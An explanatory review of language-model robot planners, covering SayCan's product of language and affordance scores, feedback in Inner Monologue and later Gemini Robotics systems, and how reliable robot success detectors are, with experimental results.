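# Language-model robot planners after SayCan: feedback, constrained decoding and asking for help

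## What did SayCan do, and what did it leave out?

In a language-model robot planner, a language model chooses a robot's next step in words and separate control software carries it out. The idea took shape around 2022, when researchers found that models trained only on text could break a request such as "make breakfast" into a sensible series of household actions. But those models had no access to the room and no information about what a particular robot could do in it. SayCan, which researchers at Google and the robot company Everyday Robots released in April 2022, was one of the first attempts to supply both. For every action the robot can perform, it multiplies two numbers, one for how well the action fits the request and one for how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position. Several of the best-known later planners start from these two numbers, and much of the work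 since has tried to make them more useful for choosing actions.

### Tokens, skills and value functions

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole phrase is the product of these next-token probabilities. If each word is one token, the probability of "find a sponge" works out as

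p("find a sponge") = p("find") × p("a" after "find") × p("sponge" after "find a")

with every factor also depending on whatever text came before the phrase. A chatbot uses these probabilities to write: it selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. But a program can equally take a phrase that already exists and compute how probable the model makes it, without letting the model write anything.

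SayCan applies this kind of scoring to the names of skills. A skill is a short behaviour the robot can already perform, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), each skill has a policy (the controller that moves the arm and wheels), a short English name, and an affordance score. This score is the estimated probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's present state. The term "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment allows a creature to do.

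One way to get such an estimate is to train a value function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the robot had completed the skill by the end of an attempt and at 0 otherwise. Three people watched a video of each attempt, which counted as a success if two of them agreed that it was. If the skill succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so a value function that predicts this reward accurately also predicts the chance of success (as long as the training does not discount rewards that arrive later). For example, when the robot's camera shows an apple and a Red Bull can, the value functions for picking up those two objects return high values, but every "pick up" skill scores low when the robot is crossing an empty stretch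 of floor.

### Scoring a list instead of writing freely

A few months before SayCan, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tried a seemingly simpler approach in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. They asked the model for a plan and passed the text directly to VirtualHome, a simulated household. Human annotators judged 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model correct, against 70% for plans that people had written in the simulator's restrictive format, but the simulator could execute only 8% of the GPT-3 plans. Some steps, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", named an action and an object that the simulator did not recognise. Other plans skipped necessary steps, such as opening the fridge before taking something out. Huang and colleagues then replaced each written step with whichever of 47,522 permitted actions was closest in meaning. This raised the executable share to 73%, but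 the share that annotators judged correct fell to 66%.

SayCan avoids the translation step by using the language model to score a fixed list of skill names rather than to write the plan. Each name's language score is the probability that the model gives to that name as the next step of the plan. Every name on the list corresponds to a skill the robot has, so the selected name does too. Scoring also produces a number for every option, which SayCan needs to combine with the affordance scores.

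The language score depends heavily on the text before the skill name. Ahn and colleagues wrote a prompt with 17 worked examples, each a request followed by numbered steps and the word "done". In a text-only simulation of 50 instructions, the planner found the right steps and stopped at the right point 10% of the time with no examples, 64% with one and 88% with all 17. Small errors in a skill's name, such as a misspelling or "a" instead of "an", could also distort its score.

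There are more general reasons for caution about using the probability of a phrase as a stand-in for the usefulness of a skill, as SayCan does. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different wordings of one idea compete for the same probability. If a model spreads its probability over "computer" and "PC", and only "computer" is on the list, the right answer gets too low a score. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) points out that the raw probability of a step is also very sensitive to the number of tokens in it. In the product above, each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a skill with a long name can start at a disadvantage unrelated to its usefulness.

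### The product and its assumption

What the planner needs is the probability that attempting a given skill will move the robot closer to completing the instruction. Call the affordance score A and the language score L. An attempt either succeeds, with probability A, or fails, with probability 1 − A, so that

P(progress) = A × P(progress if the skill succeeds) + (1 − A) × P(progress if the skill fails)

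Ahn and colleagues fill in the two unknown terms by assumption. A skill that succeeds makes progress with probability L, its language score. A skill that fails makes no progress at all. The second half of the sum disappears, and what remains is

P(progress) = A × L

The planner computes this product for every skill and selects the skill with the largest product. A constant factor shared by all the skills does not affect the choice, because only the order of the products matters.

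The derivation depends mostly on the assumption that L is the probability that a skill makes progress if it succeeds. The language model computes L from the instruction and the steps so far, without any view of the room. A probability over text is also not quite the same as a probability of progress. If a person asks the robot to throw away a can and an apple, the robot can start with either object, and either skill would almost certainly make progress if it succeeded. But the language scores of competing next steps cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of the two must score 0.5 or less. The scores may still rank the skills correctly, but they are not the probabilities that the derivation assumes. Setting the progress of a failed skill to zero is also generous, since a failed grasp that knocks over a glass counts the same as one that leaves everything in place. Finally, the product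 covers only a single step, so it is not obviously an action value, which is the expected success of the whole task if the robot takes a given action now and then follows its policy.

The affordance scores were rougher in practice than the derivation suggests. In the main tests, only the "pick up" skills used a learned value function, and its outputs had to be rescaled before they could serve as probabilities. Ahn and colleagues mapped raw values of 0.2 and below to 0 and values of 0.5 and above to 1, with a straight line between these limits, which they chose by experiment. For navigation, they used a rule based on the distance to the target. Putting an object down always received a score of 1, because the language model was expected to propose it only after a pick, and stopping always received 0.1. With so many values set by hand, it seems safer to read the product as a ranking score than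 as a literal probability.

### The selection loop

SayCan plans one step at a time, executing each step before choosing the next. Given the person's instruction and the robot's current state, it multiplies each listed skill's language score, from the language model, by its affordance score, from the value function or rule. The robot executes the skill with the highest product. SayCan then appends the skill's name to the plan text, takes a new reading of the robot's state, and scores the whole list again. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

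An invented example shows how the two scores interact. A person tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" No sponge is in view, and the list has only three skills, for simplicity.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| "go to the table" | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

SayCan multiplies the language score by the affordance score, so the robot chooses "find a sponge". The language score alone would have it try to pick up a sponge that is not there, and the affordance score alone would have it drive to the table, which is easy but not very useful.

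Once the robot has found the sponge, the value function for picking it up should rise. Even if the language scores stayed the same, "pick up the sponge" would overtake "find a sponge" once its affordance score passed about 0.49, since 0.55 × 0.49 is roughly 0.27. The language scores also change, because the plan now contains "find a sponge" and picking it up is the natural next step. But if the value function returned 0.60 at the start because another object looked like a sponge, the product would be 0.33 and the robot would reach for the wrong object.

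The example is close to a real one on Ahn and colleagues' project page. The language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest, but the affordance scores ruled it out, and the robot went to find a sponge instead.

### What the kitchen tests found

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a one-armed mobile robot, using 15 common kitchen objects and 5 known locations. The planner was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The robot received 101 instructions, first in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged each plan by whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction, and three judged the execution by whether the robot did what the person had asked. A majority vote decided each question.

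In the mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was only slightly worse there, so most of the drop in completed tasks came from the skills. For example, on instructions that spelled out every step, the share of correct plans stayed at 93% while completed tasks fell from 87% to 47%.

Ahn and colleagues also ran a version without the affordance scores to measure how much those scores contributed. This version chose the skill with the highest language score, and its plans were correct for 67% of the instructions.

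| Type of instruction | Number | Correct plans, language score alone | Correct plans, SayCan | Completed tasks, SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill in everyday words | 15 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Indirect nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 53% | 67% | 47% |
| Indirect verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| Dependent on the robot's state | 11 | 18% | 64% | 55% |
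| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 67% | 73% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 67% | 84% | 74% |

(The SayCan columns give results from the mock kitchen.)

As expected from the method's design, the affordance scores helped most on instructions whose correct plan depends on where the robot is and what it is holding. For example, a robot told to put a can on the far counter needs a different plan if the can is already in its gripper. On these instructions, the scores raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. There were only 11 such instructions, so this is a rise from two correct plans to seven, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain, although its direction is hard to doubt. The scores made no difference when the person had spelled out every step.

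Somewhat unexpectedly, scoring a fixed list of skills did not by itself improve planning, at least with this model and these instructions. When Ahn and colleagues let PaLM write its plan freely and matched each step to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, the plans were correct 74% of the time, compared with 67% when skills were chosen from the list by language scores alone. Scoring the list helped because it gave each skill a number that could be corrected using the affordance scores.

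The choice of language model also mattered. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) compares PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model tuned to follow instructions. Affordance scores raised FLAN's rate of correct plans from 38% to 70%, and PaLM's from 67% to 84%. FLAN's larger gain suggests that a better language model makes some of the same corrections by itself. It cannot make all of them, because the text doesn't indicate whether the can is in the gripper. Increasing size alone also had limited benefit. When the models wrote plans freely, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters reached 72%, compared with 74% for the model nearly nine times its size.

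Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores, or roughly ten and six of the 16 or so failed plans in the mock kitchen. On the long tasks, the planner usually failed by stopping early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Because "done" had an affordance score of only 0.1, it needed a language score nearly ten times as high to be chosen over a skill that the robot could almost certainly perform. PaLM also had trouble with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple") and with indirect descriptions such as a drink with caffeine. In a few demonstrations, the planner handled such requests when the model first wrote a short explanation of what the person wanted, which SayCan added to the prompt before scoring the skills. The affordance errors came mainly on instructions that depend on the robot's state, where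 the value functions gave wrong estimates of what was possible.

These results date from 2022, and a recent comparison is much less favourable to SayCan. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners on vague requests such as "I am thirsty", each with a picture of a room, and checked whether the planner picked out a suitable object. SayCan succeeded in 42.5% of cases with computer-generated pictures and 59% with real photographs. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, reached 50.5% and 78% on its own, and the paper's new system, built around GPT-5, reached about 95% on both. One weakness of the comparison is that the paper does not name the language model used inside SayCan, so an older model may account for part of the gap. Another is that the test requests came from the same GPT-5-written collection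 as the examples the new system retrieves, although Xu and colleagues kept the two sets apart.

### What the method left out

SayCan does not check whether a skill worked before the loop appends the skill's name to the plan. Suppose that in the spilled-drink example the robot closes its gripper and misses the sponge. The plan still reads "find a sponge, pick up the sponge", so the language model is likely to favor bringing the sponge to the person next. Driving there is feasible, and putting the sponge down has a fixed affordance score of 1, so the robot may well deliver nothing and then finish. The affordance scores give some protection, since SayCan recomputes them from the current state at every step. This is presumably why Xu and colleagues classify SayCan as closed loop, meaning that it plans with information about how earlier steps turned out. Most other accounts treat it as open loop,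 meaning that it plans without that information. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI methods for robots, notes that SayCan uses feasibility to select skills but does not verify that they were completed. Ahn and colleagues themselves list poor reaction to failed skills among the method's limitations. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) observes that SayCan in effect plans as though every step had succeeded, and presents a method that writes the outcome of each step into the prompt.

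SayCan's list of skills is fixed, so the robot cannot do a task that needs a skill outside it, even if the language model can describe the task well. Adding a skill requires a working policy, a name, an affordance score and usually an example in the prompt. The policy was the hard part when Ahn and colleagues added opening and closing drawers. Over 21 requests every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, mostly because it failed to open the drawer far enough or to close it fully. Long lists are also a problem because the language model has to score every name at every step, and moving any of 15 objects to any of 5 places already makes 75 commands if each has its own name. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, see this as the main obstacle to using SayCan where the possible commands are many or open-ended, and they build the command token by token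 instead. Many newer robots have no fixed list. According to *Physical AI*, the model π0.5 writes a sub-task in ordinary language and then generates the movements for it, so the sub-task does not have to match a listed skill.

SayCan also has no way to signal uncertainty. It selects the skill with the highest product, regardless of the margin. A skill that scores 0.27 is executed whether the runner-up scores 0.26 or 0.01, although in the first case the planner has almost no basis for its choice. The robot doesn't ask a question when every skill scores low, either. Ahn and colleagues gave "done" its small fixed affordance score so that planning would end when no skill was feasible. As a result, a robot that has no feasible skill stops in the same way as one that has finished. If someone asks for a soda and there are several on the counter, the robot fetches whichever one has the highest product.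 Ren and colleagues count SayCan among the planners that do not seek clarification, and their method, KnowNo, has the robot ask a person when more than one next step remains plausible.

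## What does a planner gain from feedback on its actions?

In SayCan, the language model reads plan text that lists a missed grasp as a finished step. Inner Monologue, which Huang and colleagues at Google published in July 2022, adds a few words to that text to describe what actually happened. It doesn't change the robot's skills or retrain the model.

### How Inner Monologue works

The prompt starts with worked examples and the person's instruction. The language model chooses a skill and the robot attempts it. Other software, or a person, then describes the result, and the program adds this description to the prompt right after the skill's name. The model chooses the next skill from the longer prompt. Because the model is frozen (its parameters never change), a failure affects its choices only while a description of that failure is in the prompt.

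For the spilled drink, the plan text might read as follows. The episode is invented, but the format is that of the kitchen experiment.

```
1. find a sponge
2. pick up the sponge [success: no] [scene: sponge, paper towel]
3. pick up the sponge [success: no] [scene: paper towel]
4. pick up the paper towel
5. bring it to you
6. put down the paper towel
7. done
```

At step 2 the gripper misses, but the sponge is still in view, so the planner tries again. The second attempt knocks the sponge off the counter and out of the list of visible objects, and the planner switches to the paper towel. The later steps have no success tag because the kitchen system writes one only after a failure.

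The worked examples in the real prompt show both reactions. The plan repeats a skill whenever it fails, even after two misses in a row, and moves to a different object when the scene tag lists different objects. In the example for "bring me a fruit", the robot looks for an orange, the tag lists an apple and a Red Bull, and the next step is to pick up the apple. None of the kitchen examples shows the robot giving up on an object that it can see but cannot lift. In a separate demonstration, Huang and colleagues made a purple block too heavy for the robot. The planner proposed finding a lighter block only after being told that the purple one was too heavy.

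### Three kinds of feedback

Success detection gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the last skill succeeded. This is enough to prompt a retry, but it doesn't show why the skill failed or what else has changed in the room.

Huang and colleagues call scene description passive when the planner receives it at every step, needed or not. The description usually lists the visible objects. In the simulated block tasks, it could also list the goals achieved so far, such as "the cyan block is on the top left corner".

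The planner can also ask its own questions, which Huang and colleagues call active scene description. After naming a skill, the language model chooses between "and continue" and "and ask". If it chooses "and ask", it writes a question for a person to answer. In one example, the robot goes to the counter for a drink and asks which one the person would like. The person wants something healthier, so the robot picks up tea. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in the kitchen but did not measure a success rate. The model also chooses when to ask without an explicit measure of uncertainty, which KnowNo later added.

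The sources of feedback differed between the three experiments, and this affects what their results can show.

| | Simulated blocks | Real tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
| Success of last skill | Script using the simulator's exact positions | Object detector and a distance rule | Trained image classifier |
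| Visible objects | Script | Object detector | Person |
| Goals achieved so far | Script | Not used | Not used |
| Answers to questions | Not used | Not used | Person, in demonstrations |

Only the real tabletop setup used automatic perception throughout. In the kitchen, a person typed the object lists, so those results show how much nearly perfect object recognition would help. Huang and colleagues also tried two automatic detectors on ten kitchen episodes, and the more accurate one, ViLD, missed 28% of the objects.

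### The scoring rule stays the same

The kitchen version of Inner Monologue selects skills by the same product as SayCan. Feedback enters only through the text on which the language score depends:

SayCan: affordance score × p(skill name after the instruction and earlier steps)

Inner Monologue: affordance score × p(skill name after the instruction, earlier steps and feedback)

Suppose the robot has just missed the sponge. With invented numbers, the choice could change like this:

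| Next skill | Affordance score | Language score, no feedback | Product | Language score after "success: no" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bring it to you" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The affordance scores are the same in both cases because the robot is in the same position with the same camera image. Feedback reverses the choice by changing which next line the language model rates as likely. The product is a better guide here because the language model now has the relevant fact, but it is no closer to a true probability of progress than it was in SayCan.

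This also means feedback can make a skill less likely but cannot rule it out. Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene. Tags can also be wrong, and a wrong tag changes the scores in the same way as a correct one. If the detector reports a failure that did not happen, the robot repeats a finished step. If it misses a real failure, the planner, like SayCan, continues as if the step had succeeded.

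### Simulated blocks: tracking the whole task

In the first experiment, a simulated arm rearranged up to four blocks and three bowls. Huang and colleagues added random errors to the camera image and to the positions where the arm grasped and released the blocks. They ran each of eight tasks 50 times with three levels of feedback. The most basic version received a list of the objects once, at the start.

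| Task | Object list only | Object list and success | Object list and goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Move all blocks to one corner or side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Put all blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Put blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Put blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Put blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
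| Stack all blocks on one corner or side | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Mean of the eight tasks | 38% | 43% | 51% |

Success feedback alone raised the mean success rate by only five percentage points. The rate fell slightly on two tasks, though with 50 runs a difference of a few points could be chance. A list of achieved goals helped more because it also shows when an earlier step has been undone. In stacking, for example, the arm can place the third block correctly and knock over the tower a moment later. A detector that checks only the last skill may never report the collapse, but the goal list gets shorter, which shows the planner which blocks to move again.

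However, the language model in the goal-list version also wrote a short line of reasoning before each action, naming the goals that remained, and this may account for part of the gain. Huang and colleagues found the reasoning useful but did not test the goal list without it, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The researchers also trained a policy, CLIPort, to map the camera image and the full instruction directly to a movement, with no language-model planner. It scored 0% on the four tasks outside its training. On its four training tasks, given an outside signal to stop when the task was complete, it beat the best planner on three, including 94% against 56% for putting all the blocks in one bowl. Feedback gave the planner a clear advantage on new tasks, but a specialised policy could still do better on familiar ones.

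### The real tabletop: two different problems

The second experiment used a real arm with a suction gripper and a camera on its wrist. In one task, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. In the other, it had to sort three toy fruits and three bottles onto separate plates. Huang and colleagues again added errors to the arm's movements and ran each version ten times per task.

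| Task | Open loop | Object feedback | Success feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the stack | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Sort fruits from bottles | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Both tasks | 20% | 45% | 40% | 90% |

The open-loop version looked for objects only once. At the start of the stacking task, the camera could see only two of the three blocks because the upper block of the existing stack hid the lower one. Without an updated object list, the planner could leave the hidden block out of its plan. Object feedback revealed hidden items but gave no direct signal that a pick had failed. That signal came from success feedback, which let the planner repeat a failed pick but did not reveal the hidden block.

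A rough calculation suggests that the two kinds of feedback removed separate obstacles. Object feedback alone multiplied the success rate by 2.25, and success feedback alone doubled it. If the effects are independent, both together should multiply it by 4.5, raising it from 20% to 90%, which is the observed rate. With 20 runs per version, the exact match is partly luck, but the rise from 4 successes to 18 is large. This is also the only one of the three experiments in which no person or simulator supplied the feedback.

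### The kitchen: recovering from interference

The kitchen experiment compared Inner Monologue with SayCan in a similar kitchen and on the same type of robot. The requests included picking up a snack, putting a Coke in a drawer and bringing something to clean up a spill. In some trials, people interfered with the robot's actions to make them fail. Over 120 trials in total, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time, while Inner Monologue succeeded 48.7% of the time with success feedback and 60.4% when it also received object lists.

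| Tasks | SayCan | Success feedback | Success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Manipulation and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
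| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

As expected, SayCan almost never recovered from interference. Feedback also helped when nobody interfered, since real robot skills fail fairly often anyway. The individual rows are weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with only about 40 trials per system and as few as four in some cells. The jump from 25% to 75% could therefore mean three successes in four trials instead of one. The overall difference between SayCan and the version with both kinds of feedback is much less likely to be due to chance.

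Even with both kinds of feedback, most of the manipulation and drawer trials with interference failed. Huang and colleagues point out that the low-level skills limit what better planning can achieve. The planner can respond to a failed grasp by repeating the skill or choosing another one, but it cannot change how the arm closes its gripper.

### Rewriting the code that moves the robot

In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the language model can make that kind of change. A frozen vision-language model, GPT-5.5, writes a short Python function to control the arm, rather than choosing from a fixed list of learned skills. The function runs for 50 time steps and receives new readings of the arm and the objects at each one. The model then receives fresh images from two cameras, the current readings, its previous code and the movements it produced, and writes a new function for the next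 50 steps. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the model can revise its code about ten times.

In one episode, the gripper closed above a box of chocolate pudding and missed it. In its next piece of code, the model noted that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough. The new function moved the hand lower, and the robot lifted the box. Inner Monologue would have had to repeat the same grasping skill, which might have failed again.

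Naouali and colleagues tested VLCP once on each of 57 simulated household tasks, and it succeeded on 20 (35.1%). The same system succeeded on only two (3.5%) when it queried the model once and ran the resulting function for the whole episode.

| Tasks | Number | Queried once | Queried every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 10 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Kitchen scenes | 30 | 3.3% | 33.3% |
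| Living-room scenes | 17 | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| All | 57 | 3.5% | 35.1% |

Under the method Naouali and colleagues use, the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap in the two smaller groups of tasks, where the success counts were six against one (ten episodes) and four against none (17 episodes). They state that the intervals do not overlap in any group. The overall gap is still clear.

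It is less clear how much of the gap comes from recovering after mistakes. The prompt tells the model that each function need only handle the next phase of the task, and its worked examples cover one phase each. If the single-query version received the same prompt, it may often have written code that was never meant to finish the task. A larger set of 75 pick-and-place episodes gives a more direct measure of recovery. In 55 of these, the robot failed at least one grasp, and in 15 of the 55 (27.3%) it later lifted the object, typically three revisions after the miss. In most of the 55, the robot used up its time on further near-misses.

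VLCP is also some way from being a practical robot controller. The simulator supplied the objects' positions, and Naouali and colleagues did not test VLCP on a real robot. The median revision took 18.8 seconds, so an episode with ten revisions would involve about three minutes of waiting.

### Current planners: planning and checking in one model

Inner Monologue (2022) used a language model to plan and separate components to describe the scene and check the result. Later vision-language models can do all three from camera images. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system with two main parts. An "embodied reasoning" model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, breaks the request into steps and judges when each step is complete. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into motor commands, carries out the steps. If the request is to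 pack for a trip to London, the reasoning model might check the weather forecast and instruct the action model to pack a rain jacket. The action model then divides this step into movements lasting a few seconds each.

The action model can also write a short plan in words before moving. In one example, a bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left. Without a separate success detector, the model next wrote that it should pick up the bottle with the left hand. On eight long tasks, however, the action model alone scored at most 44% of the available progress points, while the two-part system often scored near 80%.

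The same tests show where closed-loop systems still fail. The team ran the system with a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, and then with the specialised reasoning model.

| Cause of failed sub-task | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
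| All causes | 44.5% | 22% |

Both versions had feedback and used the same type of action model, but one failed twice as often. Most of the difference came from planning, so the planner needed to draw the right conclusion from the camera image as well as have access to it.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, checks progress while the robot is still moving. Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, explains how. The developer describes each robot ability to the model as a tool with a name and a list of inputs. When the model calls a tool, the robot acts and the program sends the result back into the same session. For physical actions, the model waits for this result before choosing another. Separately, the program can send a new camera frame about once a second, with a short prompt for a decision. If the step is going well, the model lets it continue. If the step is complete,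 the model issues the next one, and if the whole task is complete, it stops and notifies the user.

The prompt is necessary because the model does not respond to video frames alone. Developers also need to be careful with tool results. In the guide's sample code, a placeholder reports "success" after every call, whatever the robot did. Leaving it in place would recreate SayCan's problem, unless the regular camera check caught the failure.

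One advantage of this design over Inner Monologue is that the planner uses images of the scene directly and does not depend on a separately supplied list of objects. But the same model plans the step and judges the outcome, so one misreading of the image could affect both. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model correctly identifies which fifth of a task a video frame comes from 57.4% of the time. That is more often than the other models they tested, but it is still wrong in over 40% of cases.

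*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the system can now handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, using a real action model, a simulated one and a person who controlled the robot remotely. Having a person control the robot largely removes the action model's mistakes from the comparison. ER 2 did better in all three settings, but since both models receive feedback, the comparison does not show how much the feedback contributes. In November, Google DeepMind announced a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous and reliable. In early December, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page still listed ER 2 as the company's embodied reasoning model.

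These newer planners also choose actions differently from SayCan, which gave each candidate action a language score and an affordance score. In the loop Google describes, ER 2 returns the tool call it selected without scores for the alternatives, so the developer can see what the robot will do next but not how close the model came to choosing something else.

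## How reliable are success detectors?

A closed-loop planner depends on reports about its last step, and a success detector can get those reports wrong in two ways. It can report that a failed step worked (a false success), and the planner then continues, as SayCan would, as if the step had succeeded. It can also report that a completed step failed (a false failure), and the planner then repeats the step or makes a new plan to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Repeating "go to the table" wastes only a little time, but repeating "pick up the sponge" with the sponge already in the gripper may mean dropping it first.

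### What detector errors cost over a whole task

Suppose a skill succeeds 70% of the time, and a detector is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures. That is about as good as the best of the 13 detectors that Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan tested in *FailBench* (2026). A single attempt can end in four ways:

| | Detector reports success | Detector reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Skill succeeded (70%) | 53.9% | 16.1% (false failure) |
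| Skill failed (30%) | 6.9% (false success) | 23.1% |

If the robot repeats the skill until the detector reports success, the chance that a reported success is real is

P(real success if reported) = 0.539 / (0.539 + 0.069) ≈ 0.887

A task with six such steps then succeeds about 49% of the time (0.887⁶). Without a detector, the robot attempts each step once and completes all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so even a mediocre detector can quadruple the success rate.

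The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but if the arm blocks the camera's view of one grasp, it will probably block the next one too. The calculation also assumes that repeating a step does no harm, so every attempt has the same 70% chance of success. Finally, it allows unlimited retries. The robot needs about ten attempts on average to get through the six steps, but if it abandons the task after the detector reports three failures in a row on any step, the success rate drops from 49% to 33%.

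Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Detectors with the same score can have very different effects, depending on whether they make more errors on successes or on failures. All three detectors below have a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

| Detector | Accuracy on successes | Accuracy on failures | Reported successes that are real | All six steps succeed | Attempts per step |
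|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 77% | 77% | 89% | 49% | 1.6 |
| Biased towards success | 94% | 60% | 85% | 37% | 1.3 |
| Biased towards failure | 60% | 94% | 96% | 78% | 2.3 |

A bias towards reporting failure gives the best result here, but only because the example makes repeats harmless.

### How researchers trained earlier detectors

A detector built for one task can be very accurate until something in the scene changes. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) compared such detectors with a more general one. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model, on human judgements of whether the robot in a short clip had completed a named task. On a real arm that inserted and removed gears, the task-specific detectors reached 97–99% balanced accuracy and Flamingo 82–96%. These figures overstate accuracy because the test included all the training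 episodes. When the researchers switched to a camera at the back of the workspace, the task-specific detectors fell to 51–86% and Flamingo to 76–91%. Flamingo had much more trouble with new tasks than with the new camera angle, scoring only 59% in a simulated house on tasks it had not seen in training.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used GPT-4, a general language model, without further training. Software turned camera images, sound and the robot's state into a written summary, which GPT-4 used to judge whether each subgoal had been met. If one had not, GPT-4 explained why, and a planner used the explanation to write a correction. In simulation, the corrections completed the task after 79% of execution failures, against 42% when the planner received no explanation. However, the simulator supplied perfect object recognition.

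Human labels are expensive, so *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) generated failures automatically. It altered successful simulator demonstrations in seven ways to make them fail, for example by leaving the gripper open, shifting its position or swapping the target object. This produced about 49,000 training examples. The larger version of its model judged every case correctly in a second simulator, but only 64% of cases from a real robot.

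A newer detector, described in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, shows a similar gap. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on many yes-or-no labels and a few written explanations. It was right 92% and 99% of the time on two sets of simulated failures, but about 73% of the time on two sets of recordings from real warehouses. This may be because deliberately produced failures are more obvious than natural ones. A robot in ordinary use may stop a peg just short of its hole, which looks much like success.

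### FailBench: one test across many robots

Most earlier evaluations used recordings from a single source, with the same robot, cameras and definition of failure. For FailBench, published in September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. They tested 13 detectors: six general vision-language models, two models trained for robot work and five specialised failure detectors. Each detector received the instruction and a visual record of the attempt, and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

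Gemini 3 Flash had the best mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75 and GPT-4o at 0.69. Scores varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures but 0.60 on assembly tasks, in which a robot had to fit small parts together on a board. No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly, and the mean of all 13 was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A detector that is right 60% of the time on both successes and failures would lower the six-step success rate in the earlier example to 22%.

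Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the visual evidence each judgement requires. A camera can easily show that an object has moved to the wrong place, but only a few dozen pixels may show whether a gripper is touching a part. This explanation is plausible and fits the assembly results, but it is based on an informal reading of a small share of the errors. The researchers have not yet labelled the whole benchmark by failure type to test it.

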